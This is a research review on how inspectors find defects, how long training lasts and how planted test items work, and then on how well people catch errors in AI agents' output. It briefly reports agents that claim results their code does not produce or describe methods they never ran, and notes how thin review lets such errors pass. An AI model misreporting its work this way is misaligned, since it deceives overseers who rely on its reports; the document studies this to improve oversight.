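Inspectors lose the benefit of a work card when they stop reading it, and their trained skills can fade too. Most of the trials described so far measured detection while people still had the aid or soon after training. A manager who pays for training also needs separate tests of whether the improvement will last until next year and whether it extends to defects not shown in training.

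| Question | How to test it | What to do if the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gain survive without the aid? | New items on the same day, with no cues, answers or card | Withdraw the aid more slowly, or leave it in place |
| Does it survive weeks or months? | New items much later, with no training in between | Shorten the time between refreshers |
| Does it reach defects left out of training? | Include a type of defect that the trainees have never practised on | Add examples of that type |

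The razor-blade trainees, for example, did worse in sessions without their aids. This shows that they depended on the aids, but not how fast a skill fades.

### Trials with a delayed test

Few of the inspection trials described so far include a delayed test. Embrey tested his first group of students the day after training. Hrymak and Codd published their results before the aircraft technicians' six-month and one-year tests. Drury and Addison's ten-month record covers glass inspectors who kept getting faster feedback throughout, so it can't show what would have happened if the examiners had gone back to their old place. The code-review experiments tested people who still had the checklist.

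The mammography trial is an exception. Most of the radiologists took the final test three to nine months after their training, and the DVD group still did better than the control group on the experts' standard. But the researchers did not test them right after training, so it is unclear how much of the initial benefit had lasted.

An organiser can measure how much of the gain lasts by testing the trained and control groups at the end of training and again three months later. Suppose that detection rises from 70 to 85 per cent among the trained inspectors and from 70 to 72 per cent in the control group. The benefit of training is then 13 percentage points. If the trained group scores 79 per cent three months later and the control group still scores 72, the benefit has fallen to 7 points, and the inspectors have kept about 54 per cent of it.

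### Twenty minutes a week

Many airport screeners practise on a computer every week for years, so they are the best source of evidence on repeated training. Researchers ran the same six-month trial at two mid-size European airports, with 209 screeners at one and 163 at the other. At each airport, about half the screeners trained with an adaptive program and the rest with a conventional one, for about 20 minutes a week.

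The adaptive program starts by showing weapons from an easy angle in uncluttered bags. As a screener improves, the program turns the weapons to harder angles, then covers them with other objects, and finally adds clutter. The screener has 15 seconds to click on any threat. The program then shows whether the answer was right and flashes any threat on the screen. One session covers 150 to 300 images.

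All the screeners took the same test at the start, after three months and after six months. It had 256 images, half of them with a threat, and the researchers scored it with d′. The two groups started level at both airports. After three months, and a little over four hours of practice in total, the adaptive group led by about one standard deviation, so its average screener scored higher than about 85 per cent of the control group. It improved again over the next three months, but by less.

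The control groups at the two airports used different conventional programs. The first airport's program had no measurable effect, and the second's had a small one. The adaptive program also had many more weapons, angles and combinations of weapon and bag, so the trial can't show which feature mattered. The researchers had only the security companies' assurance that the control groups trained for as long. Their research group had developed the adaptive program, and for security reasons they published the size of the differences but no detection rates.

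At the start, the screeners were best at finding guns and worst at finding home-made bombs. After six months of adaptive training, they were as good at finding bombs as guns. Screeners sometimes see a gun or a toy gun at work but almost never see a bomb, so practice helped most with what they could not learn on the job. Knives improved least, possibly because they are small and have few distinctive features.

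### Defects that nobody practised on

Half of the threats in the test also appeared in the adaptive program, and each of the others was similar in shape to one that did. Over three months, screeners at the first airport gained 1.19 standard deviations on the practised threats and 0.92 on the unpractised ones. At the second airport, they gained 1.77 and 1.24. Roughly 70 to 77 per cent of the gain carried over to unpractised threats. Screeners also got better at recognising threats turned 85 degrees away from the easiest view, although at the first airport the gap between these and the easy views did not change.

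The similar shapes probably matter a lot. Smith and colleagues (2005) found that detection dropped sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the ones people had practised on. In the luggage experiment with knives, the 16 volunteers' gains did not carry over to knives of a different size, according to innovations-report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*. Inspectors who have trained on hairline cracks will probably recognise a new hairline crack, but the training may not help them find corrosion.

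Teaching inspectors what harmless items look like can also prepare them for unknown defects. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted objects and then searched simulated bags for threats. Across four experiments, they searched effectively. A factory could try having new inspectors handle good parts with every kind of harmless mark.

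The airport trials don't measure retention, because the screeners never stopped training. The same is true of a four-year analysis of 5,717 screeners, funded by Canada's air security authority. Those screeners took the same kind of test every year and did varying amounts of adaptive training in between. Training was associated with a strong improvement in detecting guns, knives, bombs and other threats. More motivated screeners may have trained more, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit. The results support making practice a permanent part of the job, but to find out how soon the skill fades, an airport would have to stop training some screeners and keep testing them.

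### How planted test items work

Practice sessions take inspectors away from their work. A planted test item, which is an item with a known defect mixed into regular work, does not. The idea is older than airport screening: in 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent described it as a frequent suggestion for helping radar operators and industrial inspectors. Airports call their version threat image projection, and it works like this:

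1. The X-ray machine's software picks a small share of bags, usually 1 to 4 in 100, and adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the live image of the bag.
2. The screener examines the image as usual and either clears the bag or presses a button to report a threat.
3. If the screener reports a fictional threat, a message says so. The screener then examines the bag again without it, because the bag might also contain a real threat.
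4. If the screener does not respond to the fictional threat within a set time, a message says that the screener has missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data Forassessing Individual Screener Performance*.
5. If the screener reports a threat in a bag with no fictional one, another message says so, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
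6. The software records each fictional threat as a hit or a miss.

This procedure measures each screener's detection rate, gives immediate feedback, and makes threats seem more common. If 1 bag in 1,000 contains a real threat and the software adds 29 fictional ones, the screener sees 30 threats in 1,000 bags instead of one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the extra threats should themselves raise detection. If detection improves after an airport introduces the system, the airport can't easily tell whether feedback, more frequent threats or the knowledge of being watched was responsible.

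### Whether the scores reflect real detection

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The screeners found 79 per cent of these items. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would mean detecting about 85 per cent of items rather than the average 79.

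Scores on planted images therefore help to identify stronger and weaker screeners, but they overstate how much a screener would really find, since screeners detected planted images more often than the auditors' items. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues also gives reason for caution, because it found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of score in one dataset and none in another.

The airport's system did not measure false alarms, because it counted all the rejected bags that had no planted image, and many of them broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Some airports insert images of complete bags instead, and could include harmless bags to measure false alarms. Factory inspectors can get the same information from planted good items.

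### When inspectors recognise the planted items

Detection of planted images rose over the four years at the airport, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had started to recognise the images. The airport had two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing about 250 threats from four angles. The average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, or about 2,760 in four years. That screener would therefore have seen each threat about five times, although the airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images every year.

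Screeners can also notice that an image looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners 600 images from an airport's own system, with and without the planted threat. In an earlier study, other screeners had judged about one image in six to look artificial, though Buser and colleagues put that study's figure at a third. Sometimes the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, or seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe.

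Only the odd angle made threats easier to find, by about 6.5 percentage points. Because it affected a minority of images, the airport's miss rate for planted threats would have been only slightly higher without it, at 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7. Images looked artificial much more often with loose items in a tray (45 per cent) than with threats in bags (7 per cent), so projecting threats onto moderately full bags would avoid most of the problem.

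Inspectors can learn to recognise a factory's planted parts too, from extra fingerprints, an old batch number or a type of scratch that the production line no longer causes. A supervisor can check for this by adding new planted items of similar difficulty every month. If inspectors find 90 per cent of the old items and 75 per cent of the new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones.

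Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it contains no planted threat. Covert tests with real items counter this assumption. In a factory, inspectors should know that such a message refers only to planted items and that they still have to judge the part.

### Bursts of frequent defects

An instructor can show extra defects in a short burst instead of spreading them through the day. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, volunteers searched X-ray images of bags for weapons. They missed 20 per cent of weapons when half the bags contained one, and 46 per cent when only 2 per cent did. The researchers tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only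 one that raised detection was a burst of bags in which weapons were common. Volunteers got feedback after each of these bags, but not during the long runs before and after, when weapons were rare. The burst also increased false alarms.

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested professional screeners. The screeners inspected five sets of bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Threats were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. Detection improved in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because only one set followed the fourth, the experiment can't show whether the improvement would last until the next shift.

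The burst seems to work mainly by making people more willing to report a threat. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift is probably somewhat smaller than the published one.

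The shift was also larger when people got an answer after every item. At a defect rate of 2 per cent, 98 of every 100 answers are "no defect", so inspectors learn to expect none. This suggests giving immediate answers during a burst or on planted items, where defects are common, and not after every ordinary item.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared a single burst of extra displays with extra displays planted throughout a session. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on a screen, where one display in ten had a T. Some students got 50 extra displays together in the middle of the session, half of them with a T. Others got 50 extra displays scattered throughout, all with a T. After each extra display, the students saw the answer for three seconds.

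Both methods raised detection on the ordinary displays by a similar amount, and students took slightly longer to decide that there was no T. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent and did not rise significantly, so the researchers concluded that sensitivity had improved. But each student raised only two or three false alarms in a session, and a criterion shift of 0.2 would have added fewer than two more, which would be easy to overlook.

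In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os and improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make the students look at more items. A factory that plants only scratches should therefore expect its inspectors to find more scratches but not more dents.

Planted items may also add little where two people already check everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

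### How many planted items to use

Suppose an inspector normally finds 85 per cent of planted defects, and the manager wants to notice quickly if the rate falls to 70. Out of 40 planted defects in a month, the inspector will miss 6 on average at the old rate and 12 at the new one. The manager could treat 10 or more misses in a month as a warning. An inspector whose true rate is still 85 per cent will miss that many by chance in about 7 per cent of months, and one whose rate has fallen to 70 will do so in about 80 per cent. A fall is much harder to notice with fewer planted items.

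| Planted defects a month | Limit (misses) | Chance of reaching it at 85% detection | Chance of reaching it at 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5% | 35% |
| 20 | 6 | 7% | 58% |
| 40 | 10 | 7% | 80% |
| 80 | 18 | 5% | 95% |

An inspector whose performance has not changed has a 7 per cent chance of reaching the limit in any month, and a 57 per cent chance of reaching it at least once in a year. The manager should therefore respond to a first alert with another 40 planted items, and retrain only if the inspector misses 10 or more again. This reduces the risk of needless retraining to about 5 per cent a year. The two-step procedure will confirm a real fall within one month about 65 per cent of the time, and within two months about 87 per cent of the time.

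An inspector who sees 200 items a day will handle about 4,000 a month, so 40 planted defects add only 1 per cent to the work. Someone who inspects ten large castings a day handles about 200 a month, so 40 would be far too many. A team inspecting castings could collect results over a quarter or pool its inspectors' scores. Pooled scores can show that the team has a problem, but not which inspector is responsible.

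Ranking inspectors against one another takes many more planted items than noticing a change in one person. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of the airport's scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences. With about 100 planted images per screener, reliability was about 70 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent took an average of 214 images, and 90 per cent took 481. The number of images needed also rose as the screeners' scores approached the maximum and became harder to tell apart. In the last half-year, reaching even 70 per cent took 189.

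The paper recommends at least 80 per cent before a score has consequences for an individual. The European Union and the United States both require more training for screeners who score below a set standard, so an airport that decides this from 100 images or fewer will send some people for training they don't need.

### A refresher schedule

1. At the end of training, test each inspector without help on 40 defective and 40 good items that they have never seen. Include one type of defect that the training left out. Average the result with the first three months of planted items to get a steadier baseline.
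2. Retest after one month, three months and six months, and then every six months. These intervals are only a starting point, since none of the trials described here compared different ones. Planted items can provide monthly figures in between.
3. Plot detection and false alarms on one chart for each inspector, and mark the limits. With 40 planted defects and a baseline of 85 per cent, the limit is 10 misses. With 40 good items and a false alarm rate that is normally 2 per cent, the limit is 3 wrong rejections. An inspector whose false alarm rate has risen to 10 per cent will reach it 78 per cent of the time.
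4. Compare the two lines. If both have fallen, the inspector probably wants more evidence than before, so tell them the current defect rate and give them a burst of frequent defects with answers. If detection has fallen and false alarms have not, the inspector has probably lost some skill and needs practice. If false alarms have risen and detection has not, go back to the limit samples.
5. When an inspector reaches a limit, give them another batch within a week. Retrain only if they reach it again.
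6. Keep the retraining short and frequent. The airport trials used 20 minutes a week, with an answer after every image and more difficult items as the screener improved. Use the types of defect that the inspector missed, and add some good items that look like them.
7. Test the inspector with new items a month after the retraining ends. An immediate test would also measure fresh memories. Even after a month, some of the recovery will be regression to the mean.
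8. If nobody reaches a limit in two rounds of tests, lengthen the interval. If more than a quarter of the team does, halve it, and check whether the product, the lighting or the standard has changed.
9. Replace planted items regularly, starting with those that nobody misses. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when average detection approaches 90 per cent, because planted items that everyone finds can no longer show who needs help.

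## How well people find errors in AI output, and what has been tried to help them

Factories can plant defective parts in regular work because they have already defined what counts as a defect. People who review the work of AI agents often have no such definition. An agent may produce a program, a report or a long record of clicks and searches, and its mistakes don't stand out the way a scratch does, since a false sentence can be as well written as a true one. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people take statements without hedges as confident, and may therefore overestimate how reliable an answer is.

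### What reviewers have to check

Researchers who study agents' failures have had to write their own lists of defects. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers used screenshots and lists of actions to examine failed runs of agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. They looked for the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing. They sorted the failures into 16 categories, such as repeating the same search, picking the wrong value or answering too early. These reviewers already knew that the run had failed, but someone checking ordinary work has to find that out first, and omissions are not visible on the screen.

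Many failures of AI research agents leave no trace in their final reports, according to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). An agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method it never ran. A reviewer can discover this only by comparing the report with the code, logs and data. Someone who reads only the report will make a search error, however good their judgement is, because the evidence is not in the report.

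The record of an agent's actions can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents tested on airline tasks. The grading software replayed the correct actions to mark each run, and in 68 per cent of the records these actions were stored as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools but the record contained the complete correct sequence, so a reviewer who trusted it would have given the agent credit for the grader's work.

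Sometimes there is no known right answer to check AI output against. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, including reviews written by AI. One thought an AI reviewer's point about a paper's code seemed correct, but could not be certain without having read all the code. Another checked some of the AI's points with a second AI tool, Claude Code, but this kind of check will not reveal a mistake that both tools make.

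Errors can also be rare within a document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written medical notes. They judged 1.47 per cent of the sentences, or about one in 68, to be invented, and 44 per cent of those could have affected the patient's care. If invented sentences were spread at random, about half of all 50-sentence notes would contain at least one. Reading so many sound sentences for each false one probably makes reviewers more likely to miss errors here too.

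### How many errors people catch

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at that point in the program. They recognised 49 per cent of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26 per cent of the correct ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 1.4 for the inspectors of nuclear weapon parts. The programmers were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, so their confidence did not show which judgements to doubt.

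In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that searches the web. In the first of their three studies, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right answer.

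In the third study, 12 other employees judged answers that the agent had already produced, half of them wrong. With the agent's standard display, which lists its actions beside screenshots of the web pages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) and rejected 2 of 24 correct ones, taking almost four minutes per answer on average. With so few judgements, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 35 to 72 per cent. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which the researchers note people might not do in everyday life. Everyday detection could also be lower because wrong answers would be rarer than in the study.

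Reviewers can do much better when they know what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of research on machine-drafted medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A clinician who was in the room can probably recognise a wrong dose or a wrong body part without looking anything up. But omissions were harder to find, because the reviewer has to think of what is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

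### More code, and less review of it

These experiments measured people who had been asked to check something, but reviewers at work may not have time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI tools. The study covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

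The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company relied more on automated reviewers, and human review became rarer and less thorough.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

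For every 100 pull requests before the increase, the company now handles about 310. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold rise. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval isn't always careless, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write, but it leaves no evidence that anyone read the code.

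AI-generated code in public projects also often goes unreviewed. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. The AI label may not be the cause, however. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the review rate in AI projects was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as comparable changes by the same author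 in the same month.

When people do review AI-written code changes, the work may take longer. A study by He and colleagues found that these changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging, with no increase in rounds of review. However, a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

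### Why a flat revert rate does not measure detection

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. The share that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers call essentially flat. Neither figure shows that reviewers were still catching the defects.

The merge rate is the share of items that inspectors accept, and it does not measure whether they accepted the right ones. The revert rate depends on how many defects get past review, which depends partly on how many there were to begin with. If 1,000 changes contain 100 defects and reviewers catch 60 per cent, 40 get through. If better AI tools later put only 50 defects into 1,000 changes and reviewers catch just 20 per cent, 40 still get through, so the revert rate can stay the same while detection falls by two-thirds.

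A revert also requires someone to notice the defect and decide to undo the change instead of writing a fix. By April 2026, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had no data linking a fix to the file that needed it.

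They add that the company may have used AI for safer changes, that reverts become a smaller share as the total grows, and that their measures miss service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but this does not show that review still worked. Measuring how well reviewers catch errors would require re-inspecting a random sample of approved changes, as the glassworks examiners did with accepted tubes.

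### Practice and feedback

There are few controlled trials of ways to help people review AI output. Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 and 2026, of PubMed for studies of clinicians checking AI-written text, and of the wider web found far more measurements of how well people find errors than tests of ways to improve this. The searches did not specifically cover checklists, warnings or delayed tests, so they may have missed trials of those. None of the results given here comes from a delayed test, so they don't show how long a gain lasts.

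I found no trial in which reviewers practised on agent output of known correctness, got the answer after each item, and then judged new items. The nearest evidence concerns general courses about AI. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent of them did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious planted errors. The group that received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

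The course therefore did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians to test this. A course on what AI can and can't do is also different from practice at spotting errors.

Feedback has somewhat better support. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered questions with advice from an AI and learned the right answer each time. Within a few rounds, they adjusted their reliance on the AI to match its accuracy. The researchers expected this to be harder without feedback. They think feedback is rare outside the laboratory because people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know.

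This is useful, but it is mainly a change in criterion, like the one that feedback produced in Embrey's students. Someone who learns that an assistant is often wrong can sensibly become more suspicious of everything it produces, including its correct answers.

Feedback on how people check AI output might help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible misinformation in an AI's answers and recorded what people did while using them for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the results for the 77 participants. Those who let little misinformation into their final work read the task carefully and moved through the material in small steps. Those who let in more tended to skip that first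 reading and copy whole paragraphs. Reading carefully and working in small steps may simply be what careful people do, and the researchers did not teach these habits to anyone, so the study suggests what feedback could cover but doesn't show that it works.

### Warnings about likely errors

In ordinary code review, telling reviewers to look for security flaws greatly increased the number who found them. For AI output, the equivalent is to tell people where a particular model tends to fail. Researchers have grouped questions that a model often gets wrong, automatically generated a description of each group, and taught users the descriptions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) write in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that this approach "has not fully succeeded" in stopping people from relying too much on the model, and they investigate why.

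They found that failure patterns do exist, since a model performed badly on some sizeable groups of questions. They conclude that teaching these patterns could work, but needs better automatic methods of finding them and a better measure of success. They propose measuring whether users can apply a pattern to predict when the model is likely to be wrong. Users who learn the patterns well may still score badly on a test of overall accuracy if the patterns cover few of the questions.

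Warnings could also say where in a document to look. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined AI summaries of 100 hospital visits and suggests that the location of an error may depend on its type. The summaries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, so newer models may make errors in different places.

### Highlighted passages

*HoT* (2025) tested whether highlighting helps people check AI answers. In the study, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions. One group saw ordinary step-by-step answers, and the other saw answers with the supporting facts highlighted. The highlights cut the average checking time by nearly 25 per cent, to 47 seconds. They also tended to make people believe that an answer was correct, which helped them accept right answers but made them more likely to miss wrong ones.

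The evidence on highlighting uncertain passages is discouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with an AI that showed its uncertainty in one of several ways. When the display marked uncertainty word by word, people agreed with the AI more often and did not get better at detecting its errors. When it marked uncertainty for each stated relationship between facts, people clicked on fewer links, did fewer web searches and said they relied more on the AI, but they did not agree with it more often. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

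One likely reason is that people treat the unmarked text as safe, as inspectors may do with the unmarked zones on a drawing. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns of this. Methods that compare several answers from the same model don't highlight a false claim if the model repeats it every time, because the repetition makes the claim look certain.

Marking inconsistencies may work better than marking low confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The researchers suggest using software to find and highlight these. That remains a proposal, and it can't help when a wrong answer has a consistent explanation.

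### A checklist of requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several ways of presenting an agent's work. In their second study, 12 people judged answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with linked evidence, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. If the task was to find a train ticket, a requirement might be that the search covered only Fridays. In the third study, they compared the standard display with a new version that included the list and its links.

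| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2: flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 |
| Study 2: explanation with evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 |
| Study 2: requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 |
| Study 3: standard display | 13 of 24 (54%) | 22 of 24 |
| Study 3: standard display with requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 (54%) | 24 of 24 |

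The list looked promising in the second study, but each display had its own tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. In the third study, which balanced the order and the tasks, the list did not help people catch more wrong answers, though a trial of this size could easily miss a gain of 20 points. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer were faster with the list, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271.

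People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in their mistake, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. This may be because the researchers prepared the list by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Reviewers who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart, which emphasised the process most, had the lowest detection rate.

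### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Even for very experienced readers, it fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

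People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can compare the two. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments on this and similar methods, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In earlier experiments with one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduced uncritical acceptance of the AI's recommendation more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing methods did not reduce this bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

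The method also makes more work for reviewers, who have to do the task as well as check the AI's answer. That is feasible for a diagnosis, but for a program that an agent spent hours writing, it would remove the reason for using the agent. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Reviewers may respond to forcing in the same way and write down a token answer if a real one takes too long.

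### Criticism written by another AI

The best-known results on AI criticism date from 2024 or earlier. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites early work in which people who saw AI-written critiques of a summary found about 50 per cent more flaws than they did without help. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticise AI-written code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than people working alone, and judges preferred their critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

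Companies have since adopted automated review on a large scale. At He and colleagues' company, for example, it rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Their data can't show whether the bots' comments helped human reviewers find more defects or encouraged them to approve without looking.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested how well people could judge an AI's answers, or an AI's criticism of those answers, on problems where the AI did better than the people. A small AI model answered 46 per cent of mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance examination correctly. People who criticised its answers and then gave their own verdict were right 53 per cent of the time. People who instead judged an AI's criticism of the answers were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent for the AI's criticism itself. Both groups did better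 than they would have by accepting the AI's output, but they were still wrong on more than 40 per cent of questions.

Judging criticism was also quicker in some cases. On an English test with a larger model, people took 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15 minutes to judge criticism of criticism. Confidence also rose, for example from 2.19 to 3.63 on the researchers' scale for the mathematics questions with the larger model. More confidence is welcome if accuracy rises with it, but the requirements list made people surer of wrong verdicts without helping them catch more errors. A trial of AI criticism should therefore record confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts.

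## Adapting inspection methods to train reviewers of agent output

Most trials on AI output have tested new displays and prompts. A team could also borrow the older inspection methods, which are supported mainly by studies of visual inspection and partly by studies of code review. As far as is known, most of these methods have not been tested in trials with people who review agent output.

### How agent output differs from factory parts

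A team that reviews agent output must collect errors from its records or write them, because it has no stock like the defective parts that accumulate in a factory.

Many of these errors have no visible feature. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers checked Python functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and on how well known the broken rule was. A function that divides a yearly fee by 12, for example, looks right to anyone who does not know that the firm bills by the day. Omissions are just as hard to see. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the causes of 263 failed runs include requested behaviour that the agent never built and finished code that the rest of the program never uses. A reviewer can find such errors only by comparing the output with the request.

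Reviewers can run a program, which gives them an advantage over inspectors, who can't load a wing until it breaks. But the agent's own tests are poor evidence that its code works. In *TensorBench* (2026), 68.6 per cent of the failed code changes from Claude 4.7 passed at least 90 per cent of the tests the model had written.

Agents also change with each release. For Claude 4.6, the same figure was 52.6 per cent. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compares failures by both the model and the software that runs it, so a change to either could alter the mix of failures. This matters to reviewers because people gradually learn when they can trust a system, and an update can invalidate what they have learned (*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, 2019).

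### Building a set of errors

Nearly every method needs examples of agent output with known faults. The best source is the team's own records. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs from software projects that a reviewer had pointed out before the change went in, and bugs that someone reported later. They linked each later bug to the earlier change that had last touched the lines altered by its fix. This often points to the wrong change, such as one that only tidied the code, and an AI check discarded 432 of 1,168 links. Of 40 finished items the researchers examined, 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have found.

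Bugs that got past review belong in the test set first, because reviewers have already missed them. They also seem to be harder to find. The best AI reviewer found 80 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but 64 per cent of those discovered after merging.

Public collections of agent errors can fill gaps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) provides 1,403 annotated errors from agents that browse the web, edit documents and spreadsheets, or work across several applications, though some of the errors came from models as old as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Wink* (2026) notes that public lists leave out problems specific to a company's own tools, old code and ways of working.

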